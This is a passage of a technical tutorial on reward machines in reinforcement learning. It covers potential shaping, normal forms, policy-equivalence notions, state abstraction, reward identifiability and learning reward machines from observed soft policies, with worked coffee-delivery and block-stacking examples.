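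Shaping can also add states to the minimised machine. If a machine has two redundant copies of "coffee in hand" and only one gets a potential of 0.5, their rewards no longer match, so ordinary minimisation has to keep both.

Weight pushing applies the same idea to weighted automata. These automata attach a weight to each transition and, in the version closest to reward machines, add up the weights along a trace. Mehryar Mohri's method moves weight towards the start of the automaton by adding the next state's potential to each transition's weight and subtracting the current state's, which is potential shaping with γ = 1. A state's potential is the smallest total weight needed to finish a trace from that state. After pushing, ordinary minimisation finds the smallest deterministic automaton by treating each label-weight pair as a single symbol.

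A reward machine for a task that never ends has no terminal state to use as a reference point, but any fixed sequence of future labels can serve instead. Let N(u) be the return from machine state u if every label from then on is n. Using N as the potential makes the shaped reward for n equal to 0 in every state. We call the resulting machine the normal form of the original.

Minimising the normal form gives the fewest states that any shaping allows. Suppose some potential Φ makes v and w reward-equivalent. Then the original returns from v and w differ by Φ(v) − Φ(w) on every continuation. One such continuation is n forever, so this difference equals N(v) − N(w), and the returns from v and w in the normal form are equal on every continuation. When the continuation is a label ℓ followed by n forever, the return in the normal form is just the reward for ℓ. So v and w give the same reward for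 each label in the normal form, and the same argument applies to their successors.

In the base coffee machine, the reward for n is already 0 in every state. The machine is therefore already in normal form, and no shaping can reduce it to fewer than three states. In the shaped version, repeating n forever after a pickup gives a discounted return of −0.05/(1 − 0.9) = −0.5. Using this value as the potential of u1 changes the rewards 0.45, −0.05 and 0.5 back to 0, 0 and 1.

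Jenner and colleagues define another standard form, the shaped version with the smallest (optionally weighted) sum of squared rewards. It is useful for measuring the distance between two reward functions on the same diagram. It is less suitable for removing redundant states, because it depends on the transitions into a state as well as out of it. Two redundant copies of "coffee in hand" can therefore end up with different rewards.

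### Comparing machines with different diagrams

To compare two arbitrary machines, we can run them in parallel, as in the test for reward equivalence, and record every pair of states (u, v) they reach. For each pair and each label, write down the equation

ρ₂(v, ℓ) = αρ₁(u, ℓ) + γΦ(u′, v′) − Φ(u, v),

where (u′, v′) is the next pair. The unknowns are the scale α and one potential for each pair. The machines pass the test if these linear equations have a solution with α > 0.

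One example compares the base machine with a delayed-reward machine that has four states: t0 (no coffee), t1 (coffee in hand), t2 (coffee delivered, reward not yet given) and t3 (reward given). The delayed-reward machine gives 0 for the delivery, then 1 on whatever label comes next. Running the two machines in parallel reaches the state pairs (u0, t0), (u1, t1), (u2, t2) and (u2, t3).

- In every pair except (u2, t2), the label n pays 0 in both machines and leaves the pair unchanged, so the equation is 0 = 0.9Φ − Φ and the potential is 0.
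- From (u2, t2), the late machine pays 1 and the base machine 0, so Φ(u2, t2) = −1.
- For the delivery, the equation is 0 = α · 1 + 0.9 · (−1) − 0, so α = 0.9.

The remaining equations also hold. The machines have different numbers of states and give different rewards on every trace that contains a delivery. They still make the same policies optimal in every environment, because giving the reward one step late multiplies every return by 0.9.

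Passing the test is sufficient in general because the potential terms telescope. On any run, the second machine's return is α times the first machine's return, minus the potential of the start pair, and no policy can affect α or that potential.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't directly imply that passing is also necessary. It concerns an added reward that preserves the optimal policies for every original reward, while here both reward functions are fixed. For instance, doubling the base machine's rewards amounts to adding 1 for a delivery. This leaves the base machine's optimal policies unchanged, but it isn't potential shaping. If another machine gives a reward of −0.5 for a delivery, the same addition raises that reward to 0.5 and reverses the best policy.

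Necessity does carry over if scaling is allowed and environments can be random. Suppose two machines, with returns G₁ and G₂, make the same policies optimal in every environment. Consider the traces that eventually repeat n forever. If G₁ is the same on all of them, every choice between two such traces is a tie under the first machine. It must also be a tie under the second, so G₂ is constant on these traces too, and we can take the scaling factor α to be 1.

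Otherwise, pick a better trace w⁺ and a worse trace w⁻ according to the first machine. An environment that offers a choice between them shows that the second machine must rank them the same way. Now take a trace w with a return between the two. For some probability p,

G₁(w) = pG₁(w⁺) + (1 − p)G₁(w⁻).

In an environment where one action leads to w for certain and the other leads to w⁺ with probability p and to w⁻ otherwise, both actions are optimal under the first machine. Both must then be optimal under the second, so the same equation must hold for G₂ with the same p. If the return of w lies outside the range, the argument works with w as one of the endpoints. So G₂ = αG₁ + β for some constants α > 0 and β. The same argument in expected utility theory shows that preferences over gambles fix a utility function up to its scale and zero point.

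So G₂ − αG₁ is the same on all these traces. The rest of the proof follows Jenner and colleagues. After any prefix, every continuation adds the same amount to this difference, so each reached pair of states has a fixed value. The negative of that value is the potential Φ that solves the equations.

This result depends on allowing random environments. Suppose one machine gives a reward of 0, 1 or 2 when the first label is n, c or o, and another gives 0, 1 or 3. Both give 0 for d and nothing after the first label. If every action has a certain outcome, the two machines have the same optimal policies, because they rank the first labels in the same order. But suppose the agent must choose between a certain c and a gamble that gives o with probability 0.4 and n otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 0.8 under the first machine, so c is optimal, but 1.2 under the second, so the gamble is optimal.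 The test correctly rejects the pair, because no scale and potentials can turn 0, 1, 2 into 0, 1, 3. The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't need such gambles, because the original rewards can be varied instead.

The normal form makes the test faster. Two machines pass exactly when their normal forms are reward-equivalent after scaling one of them by some α > 0. We can normalise each machine separately, read off α from the first nonzero reward found by the parallel run, and then apply Hopcroft and Karp's almost linear-time equivalence test. If only one machine gives a nonzero reward at that point, or the two rewards have opposite signs, the test fails at once. The normal form of the delayed-reward machine gives 0.9 for the delivery and nothing afterwards, so t2 and t3 merge. The result is the base machine with a reward of 0.9 instead of 1.

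The result depends on the discount factor. The delayed-reward machine passes for every γ between 0 and 1, with α = γ. The shaped coffee machine passes only for γ = 0.9, the value used to compute its rewards. With γ = 0.8, its normal form gives a reward of 0.25 for picking up coffee and 0.75 for delivering it. An agent with that discount factor can then gain reward by picking up coffee that it never delivers.

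## Machines that share optimal policies in one environment

If an agent only ever works in one building, its reward machine only has to lead to the right behaviour in that building. Many more machines do this than scaling and potential shaping can produce. But "the right behaviour" becomes ambiguous, because machines that share optimal policies in one environment may rank the other policies differently, while machines that share them in every environment rank all policies in the same order.

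### Four ways to agree

As in the previous section, a policy may depend on the whole history, and only its expected return from the start of the run counts. In a given environment, two machines can have

- a shared optimal policy, if at least one policy is optimal under both;
- the same optimal set, if exactly the same policies are optimal under both;
- the same ranking, if one policy has a higher expected return than another under one machine exactly when it does under the other;
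- the same soft policy, if an agent that also earns a bonus for acting randomly ends up behaving identically under both.

Sharing one optimal policy is a weak requirement. Every policy is optimal under a machine that always gives 0, so this zero machine shares an optimal policy with every other machine. In the three-cell corridor, these include the base machine and a machine that gives −1 for the first coffee delivery. Those two have no optimal policy in common, because an optimal agent delivers as fast as it can under the base machine and never delivers under the other. The relation is therefore not transitive and doesn't sort machines into classes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward is consistent with whatever the agent does, which is a problem for anyone who infers rewards from behaviour.

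The soft policy maximizes a different objective, in which the agent receives at every step its reward plus λ times the entropy of its action choice, −Σ π(a | x) log π(a | x). The entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely, and the constant λ > 0 sets how much it counts relative to the reward. Shehab and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that this objective has exactly one optimal policy, so ties can't cause ambiguity. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) defines two reward machines as policy-equivalent if their soft policies give every action the same probability in every environment state after every attainable label sequence.

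Doubling all the rewards leaves the ranking and the optimal set unchanged, but it changes the soft policy, because rewards count for more relative to randomness. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, and the choice doesn't affect anything later. It picks the reward of 1 with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%. Doubling the rewards raises this to e²/(e² + 1), about 88%.

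### Why the same soft policy implies the same ranking

To compare two machines, we can run both alongside the environment, so that a state x consists of the environment state and both machine states. Let f(x, a) be the expected reward for action a in x. Cao and colleagues use the known form of the soft policy,

π(a | x) = exp((f(x, a) + γE[V(x′)] − V(x)) / λ).

Here x′ is the random next state and V(x) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards and entropy bonuses from x onwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

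f(x, a) = λ log π(a | x) + V(x) − γE[V(x′)].

If the two machines have the same soft policy, the logarithm is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one equation from the other. Writing D for V₂ − V₁, we get

f₂(x, a) − f₁(x, a) = D(x) − γE[D(x′)].

This is potential shaping with the potential −D, except that the shaping relation only has to hold on average over the next states. The terms telescope as before, so every policy's expected return from the start state x₀ is higher by D(x₀) under the second machine. Since this difference is the same for every policy, both machines rank the policies in the same order.

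The converse also holds, up to scale. In the previous section, the proof that two machines differ only by scaling and shaping needed environments with gambles. An agent can create its own gambles by following one plan with probability p and another otherwise, which gives it the corresponding weighted average of the two plans' expected returns. So if two machines rank all policies in the same order, the second machine's expected return equals α times the first's plus a constant, for some α > 0. Once we multiply the first machine's rewards by α, the difference between the two expected returns is the same for every policy. The machines then differ only by shaping on average, and their soft policies agree.

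Machines that rank policies the same way have the same set of optimal policies. Machines with the same set of optimal policies share at least one, because an optimal policy always exists.

### A reward of 0.1 for the decoration

Machines with the same optimal set can still rank other policies differently. For example, the decoration-bonus machine differs from the base machine in one entry. Stepping on a decoration while carrying coffee now gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to u2, where nothing earns a reward.

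Suppose the environment is deterministic and its only coffee station is j steps from the nearest decoration and k steps from the office. Once the agent has coffee, delivering it is worth 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ and stepping on the decoration is worth 0.1 · 0.9ʲ⁻¹. Delivery is better if 0.9ᵏ⁻ʲ > 0.1. Since 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.109 and 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, the agent delivers the coffee if the office is at most 21 steps farther away than the decoration. If the office is at least 22 steps farther, the agent steps on the decoration, which ends the task without a delivery.

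We only need to check this at the station. Each step along a shortest route to the office reduces the distance to the office by one and the distance to the decoration by at most one, so the first distance minus the second can't grow. If there are several stations, checking each of them is enough.

Below this threshold, the two machines have the same optimal set, provided no decoration lies on any shortest route from the station to the office. If a decoration lies on one of two equally short routes, both routes are optimal under the base machine, but only the route without the decoration is optimal under the decoration-bonus machine. The machines then share an optimal policy but have different optimal sets.

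The ranking example uses the corridor with the hall in the middle and adds an alcove off the hall that contains a decoration. From the alcove, the agent can only return to the hall. The office and the decoration are both two steps from the station, so the optimal set is the same under both machines, and an optimal agent produces c n o. The example compares two worse policies. A clumsy agent fetches coffee, steps into the alcove and then delivers, producing c n d n o. A slow agent walks back to the station twice before delivering, producing c n c n c n o.

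| Policy | Base machine | Decoration-bonus machine |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Clumsy | 0.656 | 0.081 |
| Slow | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The order of the clumsy and slow policies reverses, so the machines don't have the same ranking. By the result above, they can't have the same soft policy either.

The next table compares four machines to the base machine in the corridor with the alcove. The shaped machine, from the previous section, gives part of the reward for picking up coffee.

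| Machine | Shared optimal policy | Same optimal set | Same ranking | Same soft policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped coffee machine | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Base machine with doubled rewards | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Decoration-bonus machine | yes | yes | no | no |
| Zero machine | yes | no | no | no |

The ranking of policies matters if the agent may not find an optimal one. For this reason, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) suggests that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent. A learning algorithm that stops at a mediocre policy could stop at a different one under the decoration-bonus machine, even though the optimal policies are the same.

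### When the agent can merge machine states

The environment also affects how much of the machine state an agent must track. Merging two machine states u and v means treating the product states (s, u) and (s, v) as one for every environment state s. The full machine may still run and determine the rewards, while the agent sees only the merged state.

The strictest standard for a safe merger is bisimulation. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) adopt it for decision processes in *Equivalence notions and model minimization in Markov decision processes*. It sorts states into blocks so that, for every action, all states in a block have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each block. Dean and Givan (1997) adapt the refinement method for automata to find these blocks in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*. They start with a partition and split any block whose states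 have different probabilities of reaching some other block. Every starting partition leads to a unique coarsest result, so the smallest process is again unique if the starting partition groups states by their rewards.

In the corridor without the alcove, the product with the base machine has seven reachable states. Bisimulation merges the three in which the delivery is done, because the reward is 0 forever after, wherever the agent stands. This leaves five blocks. The other four states can't merge because their optimal values (1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729) all differ.

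If two machine states are reward-equivalent, bisimulation merges them in every environment. It can also merge machine states that are not reward-equivalent if their rewards never differ in the given environment. For example, an agent may collect coffee in either a paper cup or a china cup and earn a different reward for delivering each to the office. If the agent can never reach the office, bisimulation can merge the machine states for the two cups.

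An agent that only needs to act optimally can merge more states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) distinguish five levels of merging in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. Walsh, Li and Littman restate these levels, along with the guarantees, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Some of the guarantees concern Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a value estimate for each state and action. After every step, it moves the estimate for the state it was in and the action it took towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Merged states share their estimates.

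| Level | What merged states have in common | Is planning with merged states optimal? | Does Q-learning find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | rewards and probabilities of reaching each merged state | yes | yes |
| Qᵖⁱ | value of every action under every policy | yes | yes |
| Q* | value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | yes | yes |
| a* | an optimal action and its value | yes | yes, though its estimates may never settle |
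| π* | an optimal action | not always | not always |

Walsh and colleagues give bisimulation as an example of the model level, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* shows that merging at the model level always satisfies bisimulation, but that bisimulation sometimes allows more merging.

The cups also illustrate the a* level. In the corridor with the alcove, suppose the station hands out either kind at random and both earn 1 on delivery. The rewards match those of the base machine with a paper cup and those of the decoration-bonus machine with a china cup. When the agent is in the hall with coffee, going to the office is worth 1 with either cup. Entering the alcove is worth 0.81 with a paper cup, because the agent can still deliver two steps later, but only 0.1 with a china cup.

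If the agent merges the two cups, its estimate for the alcove ends up between 0.1 and 0.81, depending on which cup it held on its most recent visit. The estimate may keep drifting, but it stays below 1, so the agent still goes to the office. Walsh and colleagues state that the estimates converge if the agent explores with a fixed policy. Each cup then accounts for a stable share of the visits to the alcove.

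If only a second step onto the decoration gave the 0.1 and ended the task, the two cups could merge at the Q* level until the agent first stepped on it. One visit to the alcove followed by a delivery would be worth 0.81 with either cup. The cups still could not merge at the Qᵖⁱ level, because their values would differ under a policy that visits the alcove twice.

Merging at the π* level can lead to the wrong choice earlier on. Suppose the hall leads to an espresso station on the left, a filter-coffee station on the right and the office straight ahead. Espresso earns 1 on delivery. Filter coffee earns 0.1 at pickup and 0.5 on delivery, and only the first cup counts. Choosing espresso is worth 0.81, compared with 0.1 + 0.81 · 0.5 = 0.505 for filter coffee.

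Once the agent has a cup of either kind, the best action in every cell is the same, so the agent can merge the two states at the π* level. But then it has only one estimate, m, for the value of delivering a cup from the hall. It values espresso at 0.81m and filter coffee at 0.1 + 0.81m, so it picks filter coffee whatever m is.

The agent can still act optimally with the merged states, because it can follow the plan "go left, come back, go straight on" without remembering which coffee it has. Q-learning has trouble because it compares values, which merging has mixed up. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly for a good policy may still work.

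Another example is a grid world whose state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Merging states at the Q* level lets the agent ignore the counter. At the a* level it can also ignore the colour, so the size of the merged process no longer depends on the number of colours. At the π* level only one coordinate remains, and planning produces a suboptimal policy. Of the five levels, a* gives the smallest process in which planning is still guaranteed to produce an optimal policy.

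### Reward changes with no effect in one environment

Another approach is to keep the states fixed and ask how far the rewards can change. Skalse and colleagues answer this question for general reward functions R(s, a, s′) in a known environment. Their results apply to reward machines through the product, but a reward machine's rewards can vary less, because it must give the same reward whenever the same label occurs in the same machine state.

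If an action can lead to several next states, the rewards for those transitions can change without affecting any policy's Q-function, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. It also allows any change to the reward for an impossible transition.

For example, suppose pressing the button on a coffee machine produces the label c with probability 0.8 and a new label, "jam", otherwise. The base reward machine gives 0 for both labels. If we change the reward in u0 to 0.2 for c and −0.8 for a jam, the average reward is still 0.8 · 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.8 = 0. The two reward machines therefore have the same optimal set, ranking and soft policy in this building.

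Skalse and colleagues prove that the soft policy determines the reward function up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping. Cao and colleagues reach a similar result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on state and action consists of nk numbers, but the soft policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n numbers free, one potential for each state.

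These potentials can depend on the agent's location, so they allow more changes to a machine's rewards than potentials on machine states alone. In the corridor without the alcove, the agent enters an end at every odd step and the hall at every even step. An extra 0.1 for every c and every o therefore adds 0.1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.53 to the discounted return, whatever the agent does. If the agent can wait in the hall, the extra reward favours policies that keep moving.

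If only the optimal set has to stay the same, the freedom is much greater. Let Ψ assign any number to each state. A new reward function R₂ has the same optimal actions as the old one if

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. In other words, we can choose new values for all the states and make the suboptimal actions worse by any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function with the same optimal actions in all states has this form.

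This theorem doesn't cover the decoration-bonus machine, because the optimal actions aren't the same after every history. Once the agent has stepped on a decoration while carrying coffee, it should still deliver the coffee under the base machine, but all its actions are equally good under the decoration-bonus machine. A separate theorem applies to the runs that an optimal agent produces. It allows rewards to vary much more in states that such an agent never visits, provided they don't make it worthwhile to go there. In the coffee example, this condition is the 22-step threshold.

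### Moving to another building

Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for any desired expected rewards, some S′-redistribution in the old environment produces them in the new one for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

In the jam example, the changed rewards can lead to a different optimal policy if the coffee machine becomes less reliable. Suppose it works only half the time. Under the changed rewards, the agent then loses an average of 0.5 · 0.8 − 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.3 each time it presses the button. If the office is five steps away, having a cup of coffee in hand is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. A press is therefore worth −0.3 + 0.9 · 0.5 · 0.656 ≈ −0.005, plus the option to try again, which has no value if every press has a negative expected return. The agent never presses the button, although under the base reward machine it would keep trying until it got coffee.

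The proof depends on rewards that vary with the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and the action, S′-redistribution can't change them. But reward machines give rewards that depend on the next state, because the label usually depends on it.

### What several environments reveal

Every additional environment rules out some machines, since a candidate has to fit the agent's behaviour in all of them. Suppose we know the reward machine is the decoration-bonus machine but don't know the size x of the bonus. In a building where the office is m steps farther from the station than the decoration, an optimal agent delivers if x is less than 0.9ᵐ and takes the decoration if x is greater. If it delivers when m is 21 and takes the decoration when m is 22, x must be between 0.098 and 0.109.

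More buildings of this kind can't narrow the range further, because m is a whole number, but adding an element of chance removes this limit. Suppose a lift reaches the office with probability p and otherwise gets stuck for good, and the office by lift is as far away as the decoration. The agent takes the lift if p is greater than x, so an observer can find x as precisely as they like by varying p. For ordinary optimal agents, Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin, Singh and others showing that suitably chosen environments determine a reward that depends only on the state, apart from its scale and an added constant.

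A soft agent reveals more because the probabilities of its actions show how much better one action is than another. In the example above, a single building with a reachable decoration is enough to determine x. For general rewards f(s, a), one environment leaves one number per state open, but Cao and colleagues prove that two can determine the reward up to an added constant. The two agents must have the same rewards but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Let E and Ẽ be expectations in the two environments. The condition is that the equation

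w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

holds for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknowns, so the condition holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains a failure of the condition in terms of shaping. If non-trivial potentials for the two environments satisfy it, the shaped reward fits both agents just as well as the original.

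Even when the condition holds, the answer may be unreliable in practice because observers have to estimate the policies and transition probabilities from data. Cao and colleagues note that small errors in these estimates can have large effects if the equations are close to having another solution.

The theorem also assumes that an action in a given state has the same expected reward in both environments. With a reward machine, this generally fails when the transition probabilities change, because the labels change with them. For example, the shaped coffee machine's potentials belong to machine states, which are the same in every building, so with γ = 0.9 it always has the same soft policy as the base machine, and observing soft policies in more buildings can't distinguish the two.

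For an agent with a different discount factor, such as γ = 0.8, the shaped machine makes it worthwhile to pick up coffee even without delivering it, so the machines' rankings and soft policies differ.

A deadline can replace a second environment, because a soft agent changes its behaviour as the deadline approaches. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2021)* studies which decision processes make rewards identifiable, and Cao and colleagues extend its result for deterministic processes with a deadline. They show, for example, that an observer can determine the rewards up to a constant if the agent can stay in the start state and the deadline is at least one step longer than it takes to reach the farthest state. The observer must also know the reward, if any, for the final state.

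In the corridor without the alcove, the farthest product state is the station after a delivery, which the agent reaches by producing c n o n c. If the agent can wait in the hall, a deadline of six steps is therefore enough, provided that the observer already knows the machine's states and transitions. If the agent can't wait, no deadline is long enough, because the extra 0.1 for every c and every o still adds the same amount to every run of a given length and so doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

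## What observed behaviour reveals about the machine

Someone who watches an expert agent can see its actions, but not its rewards or the state of its reward machine. Shehab and colleagues (2025) recover a reward machine from the observed actions. They assume that the observer knows the environment and its labels, and that the expert follows the soft policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The method only has to find a machine with the same soft policy in that environment, preferably one with as few states as possible. Having the same soft policy is the strictest of the four senses of policy equivalence in the previous section.

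### Recording behaviour without the machine state

The expert's choice depends on the environment state s and the machine state u. The observer can't see u, but does see the labels that led to it. Shehab and colleagues therefore define the prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action a in environment state s after each label sequence σ. It covers every σ that the environment can produce and every s in which such a run can end. If δ*(σ) is the machine state after σ, then

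π_tree(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(σ)).

The sequences form a tree that branches at every possible next label, hence the name. The depth-l restriction covers sequences of up to l labels.

A soft expert takes every action with positive probability, so its runs eventually include every attainable sequence up to any given depth. With enough runs, the observer can estimate these probabilities by counting. An ordinary optimal agent takes only optimal actions, so the observer would see only the sequences those actions can produce.

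For example, suppose the expert follows the base machine in the corridor with the hall in the middle, and the weight λ on the random-action bonus is 1. Only the hall offers a choice. There, the expert goes right, towards the office, 45% of the time before it has coffee, 58% while it has coffee and 50% after the delivery. The observer can attach these numbers to the empty sequence, the sequence c n and the sequence c n o n, respectively.

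### From different choices to different machine states

The method relies on a short lemma. If the expert's action probabilities in the same environment state differ after σ and σ′, the two sequences lead to different machine states, because the probabilities depend only on the environment state and the machine state. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of sequences a negative example. In the corridor, each pair of the three sequences above is a negative example, so the machine must have at least three states.

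The converse is false, because an expert may behave identically in two different machine states. For example, in the corridor where the agent can't reach the office without coffee, the two-state coffee-blind machine explains all the observed behaviour.

To find a machine that fits the negative examples, the method writes a satisfiability (SAT) problem, a set of conditions on true-or-false variables that a general-purpose solver can handle. For a machine with n states, the variable b(i, ℓ, j) is true if label ℓ leads from state i to state j. State 1 is the start. The conditions are:

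- For each state i and label ℓ, exactly one of the variables b(i, ℓ, j) is true.
- For each negative example, the two sequences end in different states.
- Optionally, if a label leads into a state, the same label then leaves the machine in that state.

To express the second condition, the method arranges each label's variables in a matrix. It starts with a vector that has a 1 for the start state and 0 elsewhere, then multiplies it by the matrix for each label in the sequence. The single 1 in the resulting vector marks the state at the end of the sequence. The vectors for the two sequences in a negative example must have their 1s in different positions.

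The optional "non-stuttering" condition suits tasks where the time spent on each stage doesn't matter. It lets the method discard negative examples that differ from shorter ones only in repeated labels. It would be wrong for a task such as "produce o twice in a row", where the second o has to change the machine's state again.

The search starts with one state and adds more until a machine fits, as does the exact version of JIRP, which learns from observed rewards. A single negative example rules out the one-state machine.

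### How much behaviour is enough

The observer can record sequences only up to some depth l, and the expert might change its behaviour after that. Shehab and colleagues prove that if l is at least |S| · u_max², any machine with at most u_max states that fits all the negative examples up to depth l also fits all the longer ones. Here |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper bound on the number of states in the true machine.

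Suppose a candidate machine fits up to this depth but fails on a longer negative example. Then in some environment state s, the expert acts differently after σ than after σ′, but the candidate ends in the same state after both. As in the parallel-run bound for JIRP, we can cut the steps between any two visits to the same triple of environment state, true machine state and candidate state.

This shortens each sequence to at most |S| · u_max² labels, one for each possible triple, without changing the triple in which it ends. The two sequences therefore still take the true machine to the same two states, so the expert still acts differently in s, and they still take the candidate to a single state. The shortened pair is thus a negative example within the recorded depth, and the candidate violates it, which contradicts the assumption.

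In practice, a much smaller depth can be enough. The true machine fits every negative example, so the solver never rules it out. If all the machines that fit at some depth are policy-equivalent, they are therefore policy-equivalent to the true one, and the observer can stop there. But this depends on knowing u_max. If a task has a fifth stage that the expert reaches only after ten labels, the observer may find a unique four-state machine at depth 6 and stop too early.

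### Does a fitting reward exist?

The search so far yields only a machine's states and transitions. The method then gives each product state (s, u) the action probabilities that the observer recorded for the expert in s after any sequence leading to u. It then looks for rewards ρ(u, ℓ) that make this policy the soft policy.

The proof shows that the copied policy is well defined and that, with enough depth, it reproduces the expert's behaviour after every sequence. Policy equivalence concerns the soft policies that rewards produce, so the theorem also requires suitable rewards, but the proof assumes that these exist rather than showing it.

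An example shows that this assumption can fail. An agent starts in a lobby and goes either to the west room, where it receives a letter, or to the east room, where it receives a parcel. From either room it can go to a red desk or a blue desk, and then it leaves the building for good. It gets a reward of 1 for taking a letter to the red desk or a parcel to the blue desk. With λ = 1, the expert goes to the red desk 73% of the time from the west room and 27% of the time from the east room.

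The expert is never in the west room with a parcel or in the east room with a letter, and it has nothing left to decide once it reaches a desk. Its choices in any one place therefore never depend on the past. This leaves no negative examples at any depth, so the search stops at a one-state machine. But in a one-state machine, the reward for each desk is the same whichever room the agent comes from. A soft agent would then choose the red desk with the same probability from both rooms, so no choice of rewards for this machine fits the expert's behaviour. The smallest machine that fits has two states, one for letters and one for parcels.

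With unrestricted rewards, this problem can't arise. Cao and colleagues prove that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the soft policy for some reward on states and actions. In the example, such a reward could depend on the room, but a reward machine's rewards can depend only on the machine state and the label. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) study restrictions of this kind for agents with a deadline. A reward fits if it has the required form and produces the observed policy, and the researchers note that no such reward may exist.

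The gap is easy to close in principle. Fitting rewards exist exactly when a system of linear equations has a solution, where the unknowns are the rewards and the value of each product state. If there is no solution, the search can try another machine of the same size and then larger ones. With enough depth, the search must eventually succeed, because the true machine fits with its own rewards.

### Patrols and blocks

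Shehab and colleagues tested the method with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the first task, an agent patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D on a 4 × 4 grid, where it sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The true machine has four states, so the depth bound is 16 · 4² = 256. At depth 6, the solver found exactly six machines. The start state has a fixed name and the other three can swap names in six ways, so all six were the true machine with its states renamed.

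The non-stuttering condition reduced the number of negative examples in this task from 168,341 to 7,264, and the solver's running time from 6.97 to 0.81 seconds. The time needed to write the negative examples into the SAT problem fell even more.

In the second task, a hallway separates the rooms on a 3 × 3 grid. The grid has fewer cells, so the depth bound is lower, but the agent needs at least five labels (A, hallway, B, hallway, C) to reach the last machine state, compared with three in the first task. At depth 9, the solver again found only renamings of the true machine.

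The other tasks involve three coloured blocks on three piles. An action moves the top block from one pile to another, and there are 60 possible configurations. In the simpler task, the robot earns a reward of 1 for building configurations a, b and c in that order. The solver found two machines, the true one and its only renaming.

| Task | Environment states | Depth bound | Depth used | Negative examples | Solver time |
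|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |
| Stack | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s |
| Stack-avoid, three machine states | 60 | 540 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 s |

Whenever the solver returns a renaming of the true machine, fitting rewards certainly exist.

### A smaller machine that forgets a failure

In the stack-avoid task, the robot has to build configuration a and then b without passing through a bad configuration, d. The true machine has four states:

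- u0, the start;
- u1, after a;
- u2, success, where the robot receives 1 at every step forever;
- u3, failure, where it receives 0 forever.

Passing through d gives an immediate reward of 0.2 and leads to u3.

Nothing the robot does in u2 or u3 affects its later rewards, so in both states it picks actions uniformly at random to get the largest bonus for randomness. It therefore behaves the same way after the successful trace "a, intermediate configuration, b" as after the failed trace "a, intermediate configuration, d, b", so no negative example can separate u2 from u3.

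With three states allowed, the solver found a single machine, apart from renaming, in which success and failure are the same state. Because the search starts small and stops at the first size that fits, it would never return the true four-state machine, however long the observer watched. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted, partly because the conditions don't require every state to be reachable. The fourth state can be a redundant copy of another state, or a state that no trace leads to, with transitions that the data barely restrict.

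The true machine gives different rewards in u2 and u3, so minimising it under reward equivalence would not merge them. Potential shaping makes the merger possible. If the first reward of 1 comes with b itself, the rewards from that moment on have a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The three-state machine can give that 10 for b and nothing afterwards, and keep the 0.2 for d. The two machines then have the same soft policy in every environment, as long as γ is 0.9 and the task never ends.

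The smaller machine no longer records whether the robot reached the final state through b or through d. This would matter in an environment where the robot's later actions could still affect its rewards. Suppose the laboratory adds a reset button that clears the table and starts a new attempt, and that rewards from all attempts count towards one discounted return. Under the true machine, an optimal robot presses the button after a failure, because it would otherwise receive nothing more, but not after a success, because a new attempt would interrupt the stream of rewards. Under the three-state machine with the rewards above, it also presses the button after a success, and keeps rebuilding the stack to collect another 10.

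Success and failure are the same product state when the block configuration is the same, so no choice of rewards can make a soft agent press the button more often after one than after the other.

Even without a button, the last step of the method may return rewards that fit the expert's behaviour only in the original environment. Cao and colleagues compare this kind of problem to the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model of their past decisions may fail to predict their response to a new policy.

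### Learning from a limited number of runs

In these experiments, the solver had the exact action probabilities. With a finite number of demonstrations, the observer has only estimates, so the method counts a pair of sequences as a negative example only if the difference in behaviour is too large to be explained by chance. Fewer demonstrations yield fewer negative examples, so more machines fit the data.

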